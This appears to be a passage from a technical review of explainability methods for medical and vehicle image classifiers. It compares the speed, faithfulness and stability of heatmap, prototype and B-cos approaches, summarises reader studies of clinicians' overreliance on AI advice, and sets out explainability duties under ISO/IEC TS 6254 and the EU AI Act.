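Jethani and colleagues prove that the ideal explainer returns exact Shapley values, given enough data and a flexible enough network. A real explainer makes errors, which are likely to be worst on unusual films. If one training film in a thousand contains a chest tube, always ignoring the tube barely raises the explainer's training loss, even though the tube may be the shortcut the developer is looking for. By default, *FastSHAP* also trains another model to imitate the classifier on masked inputs, and that model's errors can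 affect the maps too.

*GRAIL* (2026), a study of time series, replaces a slow exact method with a trained network. Average speed-ups ranged from 33 to 257 times. But a convolutional explainer without information about position was useless despite its speed, because it learned only to return the average explanation, whatever the input.

Once trained, an amortised explainer also makes little use of the classifier. Scrambling the classifier's weights barely changes the explainer's maps, so the explainer fails the weight-scrambling test unless the developer retrains it for the scrambled network. The maps also stay almost the same when a supplier updates the classifier but not the explainer. The software should not display a map if the classifier and explainer versions don't match, and it should regularly compare a sample of maps with those from a slow method.

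Whether a trained explainer saves computing time also depends on how often it must be retrained. The explainer in *Learn to Rank* took about 4.5 hours to train on four GPUs for a vision transformer. It made up that time against three slower methods after about 1,200, 14,000 and 19,000 maps. A hospital explaining 500 films a day would produce that many maps in between two days and five and a half weeks. If the supplier updates the classifier every month, and the explainer is retrained each time, it never saves time over the fastest of the three. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) acknowledges that few people outside industry need that many explanations of an unchanged model.

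### Explaining fewer cases, or explaining them later

Explaining only flagged cases reduces the average computing time without changing any map. If the pneumonia system runs RISE only on the 5% of films where the network is least certain, the average falls from 40 seconds to 2 per film. However, a network that relies on the metal token may be very confident when it is wrong, so its worst mistakes would never trigger an explanation. Adding a random sample of unflagged films takes little extra computing time and lets the assessor estimate how often the network makes such mistakes.

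Computing explanations offline lets the hospital keep the same map without explaining fewer cases. It can run the explainer between the exposure and the reading, or overnight. At 40 seconds each, 500 films take 5.6 hours on one GPU. However, if the archive compresses the film or the supplier updates the network in the meantime, the map may explain an output that the radiologist never saw. The system should therefore store the exact input and network version with the map.

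Taking fewer samples is the simplest way to reduce computing time. But the random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting RISE from 4,000 masks to 400 roughly triples the error.

### Does a slower explainer give a better map?

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow masking methods bring little practical gain, but their evidence is weak. They plot computing time against scores in the pointing game, where a randomly chosen pixel already scores 0.61 because the boxes around the objects are so large. They also scored six faster methods against exact outlines, but not the masking methods. Their standard faithfulness measure showed no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$).

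The methods did differ in stability, measured as the largest relative change in the map over three slightly altered copies of the image, where lower is better. RISE, the slow method, had the best average rank and stayed between 0.19 and 0.44 on all eight networks, while Grad-CAM ranged from 0.18 to 1.94. Three random copies are a much weaker test than a worst-case search, but RISE also did best on the certificates.

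Rankings of methods carry over poorly between networks. In the pointing game, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55, worse than chance, on an efficient transformer with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Scores also varied with the software used. On one vision transformer, Grad-CAM's instability score was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

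Krebs and colleagues show what a choice looks like for a real system. Their network detects prostate cancer in tissue slides, each cut into many overlapping tiles, and they wanted a faster replacement for occlusion. On a slide with 1,499 tiles, they found:

| Explainer | Time per tile | Time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 1.0 min |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.2 min |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.2 min |
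| LRP | 0.11 s | 3.0 min |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.9 min |

All three CAM methods were more faithful than occlusion and LRP, as measured with ROAD, so in this case the slower method, occlusion, was also less faithful. The team then measured agreement with a pathologist's outlines and with the old occlusion maps, and asked a pathologist to judge CAM and HiResCAM without seeing the occlusion maps. They chose HiResCAM, which cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

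The procedure is sensible, but the choice between the last two methods, CAM and HiResCAM, is debatable. HiResCAM agreed better with occlusion, but occlusion had ranked lower in the faithfulness test. CAM was twice as fast. The pathologist reported that HiResCAM marked many more false positives and that CAM also showed evidence against cancer, but one pathologist's opinion can't settle the choice.

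### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes mislead, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. She also argues that interpretable models are often no less accurate, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. For example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences could match the accuracy of COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending.

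The first point applies best to explainers such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. It does not apply to the gradient, which is exact for very small changes to the input.

The second point is strongest for tables, where each column already means something. An interpretable image model first has to learn meaningful features, usually with a deep network, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy when they do this. The main alternatives are prototype networks and B-cos networks.

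### Prototype networks

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Its convolutional layers turn the image into a small grid of vectors $z$. The network also learns a set of prototypes $p_j$, normally ten per class, and measures how close the best-matching position comes to each:

$$s_j = \max_z \log\frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

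With a tiny $\varepsilon$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.2. A linear layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of these similarities. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training image. The user can then see the matching patch from that image and read the decision as "this part of the film looks like that part of an earlier pneumonia film".

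On cropped CUB bird photographs, ProtoPNet scored 3.5 percentage points below an ordinary ResNet-152 (78.0% against 81.5%) but 2.9 points above VGG-19. ProtoViT, a 2024 version for vision transformers, reached about 85% on the same birds, roughly a point above the ordinary transformer it was built on. These results support Rudin, at least for birds, which have distinctive parts that a prototype can capture, but early pneumonia may have no such parts.

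Prototype networks have been criticised because "looks like" refers to distance between internal vectors, which people can't see. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues added invisible noise that made a bird's belly match a prototype of a head. They also showed that similarity can depend on image compression that nobody would notice in the displayed patches. Each vector can also draw on much more of the image than the displayed patch. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek manipulated a bird classifier so that its prototypes were pictures of cars. A pneumonia network could likewise match two patches of lung because both X-rays came from the same scanner.

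### B-cos networks

Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele introduced B-cos networks in 2022. An ordinary unit computes $w^\top x$. A B-cos unit has a weight vector of length 1 and computes

$$\|x\|\,|\cos(x, w)|^B\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\cos(x, w)\big).$$

With $B = 1$, this is the ordinary unit. With a larger $B$, the output is high only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $B = 2$, the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ give the full output of 5, while the weights $(1, 0)$ give 1.8 instead of the 3 they would give with $B = 1$. To get high scores in training, the network therefore has to align its weights with patterns that occur in the images.

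For any given image, the whole network then reduces to one matrix multiplication, $W(x)\,x$. Each input value contributes its weight in that matrix times the value, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Computing the contribution map takes one forward and one backward pass. The network also receives an inverted copy of each colour channel, so black pixels can receive credit, unlike in integrated gradients with a black reference.

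A B-cos version of ResNet-50 reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, nearly the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. Newer recipes take the ordinary network above 80%, so the two are close only when their training is similar. The B-cos explanation map exactly summarises the network's calculation for one image, but $W(x)$ changes with the image. The map therefore doesn't show the radiologist how the output would change without the token, and its stability still needs a worst-case test.

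The evidence from images therefore suggests that the accuracy lost by making a network interpretable depends on the method. B-cos networks lose little accuracy, but their explanations are heatmaps that someone still has to interpret. Concept bottlenecks give explanations in words, but usually lose more accuracy. The loss seems to come from forcing the network to use a vocabulary that people chose in advance.

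### A selection procedure

Adding up scores for speed, accuracy and faithfulness is risky, because a very fast explainer could then make up for being wrong. It is safer to apply hard limits first:

1. Write down who will use the explanation, what they want to know and how long they can wait.
2. Set the limits: the longest delay, the available memory, whether anyone can retrain the network, and the lowest acceptable accuracy on images from a new site.
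3. Discard every option that breaks a limit, or that fails the weight-scrambling or planted-marker test.
4. Measure the rest on the same network and images for faithfulness, worst-case stability, accuracy and time.
5. Drop any option that another one beats on all four. If several remain, choose the one whose errors would do the user the least harm.

The table applies the limits to two cases. In the first, a hospital has bought a finished pneumonia network and can wait ten minutes for the explanation of each X-ray. In the second, a vehicle camera system needs an explanation for every frame live. The times come from the budget.

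| Option | Time | Pneumonia network | Vehicle camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 30 ms | Affordable, but noise may move it | Barely fits |
| Grad-CAM | 30 ms | Keep | Barely fits, and may fail with linear attention |
| SmoothGrad | 1.5 s | Keep | Too slow |
| Certified gradient map | 3 s | Affordable, but probably almost all grey | Too slow |
| RISE | 40 s | Keep | Too slow |
| Certified RISE map | 100 min | Too slow | Too slow |
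| Amortised explainer | 20 ms with the prediction | Needless, since slower maps are affordable | Fits, if retrained with every update |
| B-cos network | 30 ms | Needs retraining | Barely fits, if the maker trains it |

Few methods are too slow for the hospital. The planted-marker test matters more to the choice, because the marker, a token of 20 by 20 pixels, is smaller than one cell of Grad-CAM's grid or of RISE's masks, and either method could blur it into the shoulder. If only SmoothGrad finds the marker, the developer should use SmoothGrad to look for shortcuts, even if the radiologist gets the steadier RISE map for reading films. A hospital that trains its own network should also train a B-cos version and compare the accuracy of the two on films from elsewhere.

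For the vehicle, the first step of the procedure shows that a live map is useful only if other software checks it, because no driver can read 30 heatmaps a second. The software might check, for instance, whether the evidence for "pedestrian" lies on the road. Explaining every third frame would be enough for many such checks and would take 50 ms of computing in every 100 ms. Most people who need an explanation are engineers investigating an incident afterwards. Ten seconds of video around an emergency stop contain 300 frames, which RISE can explain in 3 hours and 20 minutes, provided the car saved them uncompressed.

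## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

A radiologist can promptly receive a faithful, stable explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis. She may not notice that the highlighted area lies outside the lungs, or may not realise what that implies about the model. If the network has misread a real opacity, an accurate map of its evidence makes the wrong diagnosis look more convincing. Measuring how often this happens requires a study with people.

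### What to measure

A study should measure how many decisions are correct, how many of the model's errors people catch, how often wrong advice makes them abandon a correct answer, and how long each case takes. Overall accuracy can hide what happens when the model is wrong. In the invented example below, a radiologist classifies 100 films as pneumonia or healthy. The model is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

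| | Without AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 80 films the model gets right | 64 | 68 | 74 |
| Correct decisions on the 20 films the model gets wrong | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| All correct decisions | 78 | 76 | 82 |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 70 | 80 | 86 |

The explanation adds six correct decisions, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but all six come from the radiologist agreeing with the model more often. She accepts 12 of the model's 20 errors with or without the explanation. Without the model, she gets only six of those 20 films wrong.

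Suppose the model is right on only half the films at a new hospital, and she relies on it as much as before. She would make about 66 correct decisions per 100 films with the AI and its explanation, compared with 75 without AI. At these rates, the AI and its explanation help her only where the model is right on more than about 71% of films.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with written explanations. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

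### Why trust and confidence are poor substitutes

Questionnaires about trust are easier to run than diagnostic tests, and their results look much better. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 reported a positive effect. But more trust is not an improvement if the model is wrong, and only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two of those six found a benefit.

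People also overestimate how well they understand an AI's output, as 27 ophthalmologists often did in one of the reviewed studies. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a diagnostic aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the aid, but their confidence was not related to whether the aid was right. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* did not test whether the students who preferred its cleaner maps could spot a wrong classification.

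### Designing the study

In a sound study, radiologists read the same films without AI, with AI advice alone, and with AI advice plus the explanation. Without the advice-only condition, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Radiologists who see a film twice may remember it. To avoid this, researchers can divide the films into three sets and the radiologists into three groups, then rotate the conditions so that each film appears in every condition but no radiologist sees it twice.

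The study must include films that the model gets wrong, without telling readers which ones they are. Some of these errors should be natural and others caused by a planted shortcut. Suppose 20 readers each see 20 films that the model gets wrong per condition and catch 40% of the errors. Even if all 400 decisions in each condition were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about seven percentage points, so a small study can easily miss a real benefit. But if half of the model's advice in the study is wrong, readers may become suspicious and rely on it less than they would in a hospital where the model usually works.

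Adding a condition with false explanations can show whether the content of explanations matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test on ten cases. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions without telling the clinicians that the resulting explanations were faulty. For X-rays, the equivalent would be a heatmap from another patient's film. If it improves decisions as much as the real one, the benefit doesn't come from information about the model.

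*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which shows every change from a correct to an incorrect decision. However, committing to an answer first may make people more careful. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which users often deferred to AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface forced them to stop and think. A study that asks for a first decision could therefore underestimate overreliance on a product that shows its answer immediately, so a hospital should test the sequence of steps it plans to use.

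The answers a study treats as correct also need checking. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants appeared to accept wrong advice in 15.6% of trials when the researchers used a dataset's original labels as the correct answers for 50 images. The figure fell to 7.8% when they used independent radiologists' labels and only the 27 unambiguous images. Removing the ambiguous images accounted for slightly more than half of the drop, and the new labels accounted for the rest.

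Tests that use ready-made images can also miss problems that arise when staff take their own. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and AI assistance did not improve the operators' recommendations on whether to take a biopsy.

### What early studies found on chest X-rays

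Researchers often compared heatmaps with radiologists' markings before testing whether the heatmaps changed decisions. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists.

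The gap was largest for lung lesions, but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, Grad-CAM's outlines overlapped the reference better than the radiologists' did. The network detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the network or the explainer caused the poor localisation. Their comparison also doesn't show whether a radiologist makes better decisions with the map.

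Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested decisions directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's predictions. A random half also saw heatmaps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the figures below are this baseline plus the reported changes.

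| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 percentage points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this gain was −2.7 to 7.2 points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a full recovery.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so the fault was visible on the screen. To benefit from the heatmaps, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, recognise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, and then discount the prediction.

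The participants were general hospital clinicians. Specialists might do better, although experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows how large an effect explanations would have to counteract.

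### What newer reader studies add

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the best result for heatmaps, which comes from Senoner and colleagues (2024). Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the model's predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones, an improvement missing from the worked example.

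Other experiments did not repeat this success. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI plus SmoothGrad maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the maps, 31% were for the worse. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical scores added. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to heatmaps, not how well an explainer works.

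One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can easily check a marked lung lesion by looking at the spot and seeing whether the tissue is normal. A diagnosis such as heart failure depends on several signs across the film, so looking at one highlighted area is less conclusive. No experiment has compared these tasks directly, and the studies also differ in readers, models and displays.

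In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each type of explanation. Across all types, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, while a box around the finding combined with a written report got the best ratings. Even with that combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and 20% partly false. The researchers assembled several of the examples from existing images and reports, so the study compares presentation formats rather than faithful explanations of one network. With only two cases per format, a difficult image could also explain some of the differences.

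In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists assess 300 cases alone and then, more than two weeks later, with AI. The system used standard descriptors of a lesion, such as margin and shape, and displayed heatmaps with its predictions. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, and specificity barely changed, from 83.0% to 83.6%. This is a useful gain for the whole system, but the explanations may have contributed nothing to it, because the study had no condition in which radiologists saw the AI's predictions without explanations. The radiologists also always used AI second, which could have affected the results.

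The few tests in working clinics have had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 emergency physicians who received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 X-rays during real shifts did not change their diagnoses. Another prospective study, at three centres, found a significant improvement. Such studies show whether a whole system changes care, but a hospital still needs a comparison with the AI's predictions alone to decide whether the maps are worth displaying.

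### Heatmaps compared with concepts and examples

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on concepts or examples look more promising than heatmaps. For concepts, the direct comparisons are small and mostly measure preference. In one, five gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to gradient maps for clinical relevance. On prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly. In a separate study, seven radiologists reported better understanding with interactive concept explanations and scored lesions more accurately. The two groups used different systems, so the type of explanation may not be the cause of the difference.

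Concept explanations can mislead in the same way as heatmaps. In a study with six clinicians, showing scores for named attributes together with prototypes raised confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. The review discusses this result under the weaknesses of heatmaps, although neither kind of explanation was a heatmap.

The evidence for example-based explanations is also mixed. The largest experiment in the review found that counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction, scored higher than LIME and LRP on trust and satisfaction. But its 118 participants were not experts, and higher trust and satisfaction don't show that they caught more errors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites Prinster and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists did better with explanations based on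 features of the individual image than with prototypes.

The two studies that reported protection from wrong advice changed the reader's task as well as the explanation. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other presented similar past cases for the reader to compare. In the second study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% among 16 readers. The benefit may come more from having to weigh alternatives than from the format of the explanation. A hospital could test this by asking readers to weigh alternatives when they are shown a heatmap.

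### The cost in time and attention

Every explanation takes time to read. If a heatmap adds five seconds per film, the worked example requires 500 extra seconds of reading, or 83 seconds for each of the six extra correct decisions. That may be acceptable in a quiet clinic but too long in a busy one. Wagner and Schlippe's participants rated heatmaps 2.06 out of 5 for speeding up diagnosis, below the 2.64 they gave to having no explanation. They rated the box with a report 3.82. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers didn't report reading times.

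*Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of software for reading eye scans, found that clinicians switched off guidance that interrupted their work. Trainee doctors asked for two or three main points instead of a full heatmap. The study recommends making AI output quick to dismiss and showing it only after the clinician has finished a first look, which would also help preserve an independent first opinion.

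*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports considerable concern that people rely too heavily on AI under time pressure or a heavy workload, but this concern is based on warnings in the literature rather than measurements. The hospital results can't be assumed to apply to driving, where decisions can't be put aside for later. At 30 metres per second, a driver who looks at a display for two seconds travels 60 metres, so even a correct explanation could cause a crash by drawing attention away from the road.

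A driving study would need a simulator and situations in which the system misses a hazard or brakes when there is none. The researchers should measure how quickly drivers take over, how often they take over unnecessarily and how long they look away from the road. They should also test short spoken or symbolic messages, and explanations that appear only after the event.

### Which of the four users the evidence covers

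Nearly all of these studies concern operators, specifically clinicians. For developers, the positive evidence consists of cases where explanations exposed a problem, such as the shortcuts DeGrave and colleagues found in COVID-19 detectors. Zhong and colleagues found that a version of their network trained without the lesion descriptors could predict correctly while its heatmaps marked irrelevant structures. Accuracy alone would not have raised the suspicion that the network relied on those structures, but confirming it would require intervening on them.

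Developers are better placed than clinicians to benefit from such maps because they can look at hundreds of films, know what the colours mean and can follow up a suspicion with an experiment. The bones highlighted in the biased pneumonia model's maps did little for a clinician diagnosing one patient, but could have helped a developer decide what to test next. Still, success stories don't show how many shortcuts developers miss, or whether they would have found the same ones without maps. A controlled test could give developers several networks, some with planted shortcuts, and let only half the developers use explanations. It should record how many shortcuts each group finds, how many false alarms it raises and how many hours it spends.

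Reader studies could give the safety assessor evidence about a product, but they don't test whether explanations help him make better approval decisions. For patients, the closest evidence comes from skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). Lay participants who saw explanations, including some written by a language model, became more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Patients who want to dispute a diagnosis need to recognise when the stated reason doesn't fit their case, so a study for patients should include explanations with errors they could notice, such as a symptom they never had.

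## Meeting technical standards and legal duties

A supplier who has tested an explainer thoroughly still has to show an auditor or regulator that the product meets the rules. Some of those rules are only guidance, which describes options, so nobody can fail it. A requirement states a result that the supplier must achieve, but it may not specify how to measure that result. A test with a pass mark fixes the data, the procedure and the score that counts as a failure. For the pneumonia detector, the difference might look like this:

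- Guidance: developers can use heatmaps to look for shortcuts.
- Requirement: the system shall let radiologists interpret its output correctly.
- Test with a pass mark: remove the metal token from 1,000 films. The product fails if more than 2% of the diagnoses change.

Two assessors could disagree about whether a product meets the requirement, but they should get nearly the same result from the test.

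### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The main international text on explainability is ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is a technical specification, which ranks below an international standard. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on a full standard.

The ISO/IEC document describes ways to meet the explainability aims of developers, users, auditors, regulators and the people a system affects. Clause 6 covers those aims, clause 7 the stages of a system's life, clause 8 the properties of explanations, and clause 9 the methods. Its table of contents marks all three annexes as informative, so they contain no requirements.

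Clause 9 covers post-hoc explainers such as heatmaps, models that are interpretable by design, and empirical methods such as error analysis and ablation, in which a tester removes something and measures the effect. Removing the token and counting the changed diagnoses could therefore qualify as an explainability method, even though it produces no heatmap.

The definitions are looser than a safety assessor might expect. ISO/IEC defines an explanation as a way of expressing either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whatever the system used. A sentence pointing to an opacity in the lung could therefore qualify as an explanation even if the network responded to the token. Clause 6 also allows explanations for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's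 inner workings.

The 30 defined terms do not include faithfulness or stability. The closest is behavioural accuracy, which measures how well the outcomes an explanation suggests match the system's actual decisions. As with AXE, an explanation that names the token and one that names the inverted colours could score equally well on it.

The scope and definitions of ISO/IEC TS 6254 set no minimum score for faithfulness or robustness. Clause 7.4.2 covers the evaluation of the explainability component in about two pages, so an assessor should check any claim of a "TS 6254 pass mark" against that clause. The document is still useful as a shared vocabulary and a list of options. Its annex on limitations is also worth reading. The March 2025 draft included headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, which are all risks for a radiologist reading a heatmap.

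### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. For the pneumonia detector, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Articles 13, 14 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software.

**Article 13**, on transparency, requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*, online edition of the law as at 27 July 2026). The instructions for use must state the tested accuracy and robustness, foreseeable risks and the computing resources needed. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't name heatmaps, concepts or any other method. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links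 explainability techniques to several of these points. That is a sensible engineering reading, but a supplier could argue that a clear manual and well-calibrated probabilities are enough.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, comes closest to mentioning explainers. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the system and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

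According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as data, documentation and robustness. But awareness of overreliance is a weak standard, because a radiologist can attend training on it and still accept the next wrong diagnosis. A study that counts how many of the model's errors she catches would be much better evidence than an attendance list, although the article doesn't require one.

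Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it gives no figures and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, aim to inform that work and describe a gap between the law's terminology and machine-learning research.

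It is unclear whether Article 15 covers manipulated explanations. Its example of an adversarial attack is an input designed to make the model "make a mistake", and changing the heatmap while the diagnosis stays correct does not cause a mistake in that sense. However, the article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs. Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, information that explains a decision is part of the output. A court would not have to read the Act the same way, but if it did, a heatmap that an outsider could easily change would be a compliance problem. The third-party requirement would not apply to a supplier who trains its own network to produce misleading maps.

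Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* shows how easily a requirement can be reduced to paperwork. One of its yes-or-no checks is whether the supplier has completed and recorded robustness test reports, and the answer would be "yes" even if the results were poor.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, except those for critical infrastructure.

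A pneumonia detector is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, which falls under Annex I. A patient therefore can't usually rely on Article 86, but might be able to if the hospital used the software to triage emergency patients, a use listed in Annex III. Even where Article 86 applies, the deployer doesn't have to produce a heatmap. It could explain that the software flagged the film, and that a radiologist saw an opacity in the left lung and based her decision on it.

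An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have little practical effect because of these limits and because it overlaps with an existing right in EU data protection law.

### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 13 to 15 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the new dates:

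- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

The pneumonia detector therefore has until August 2028. The law firm also points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, this could be disputed because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III.

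Suppliers also lack the harmonised European standards that would make the requirements concrete. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing these standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching requirement. Following an international specification such as TS 6254 does not by itself create this presumption.

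According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the Commission first proposed making the start of the duties conditional, but lawmakers chose fixed dates while acknowledging that the necessary standards were not in place. The duties could therefore begin before the standards are ready.

MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that medical device makers wanted to meet the high-risk requirements through existing device law alone, but lawmakers refused. The Commission can still limit requirements that duplicate device law, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 2 August 2027 as its deadline for specifying such limits. A supplier should check the result before designing its documentation around the present text.

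### Vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to the errors of AI components, and manufacturers are expected to support their safety claims with a structured argument and evidence. An explanation map can be part of that evidence. If a manufacturer's argument relies on software that uses these maps to check whether the network's evidence for "pedestrian" lies on the road, the manufacturer also has to show that the maps are reliable enough for that check.

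In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper separates the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot needs during a flight. For pilots, it covers what to explain, in how much detail and when. The paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

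In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator jointly published transparency principles for medical devices. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The principles are not binding, and a manufacturer could follow them without displaying a heatmap.

### The reporting checklist for attribution maps

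Sarpong and Commey offer something more precise in their ten-item checklist for additive feature attribution, the family of methods that divide a prediction among the input features. It asks for:

1. the model, its training and the exact number being explained;
2. what counts as a feature, and how the software turns the scores into a picture;
3. the reference image;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent;
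5. the path or the sampling plan;
6. the axioms the method satisfies and those it doesn't;
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error;
8. the result of at least one randomisation check;
9. at least one faithfulness score and one stability score;
10. the known failure modes that apply.

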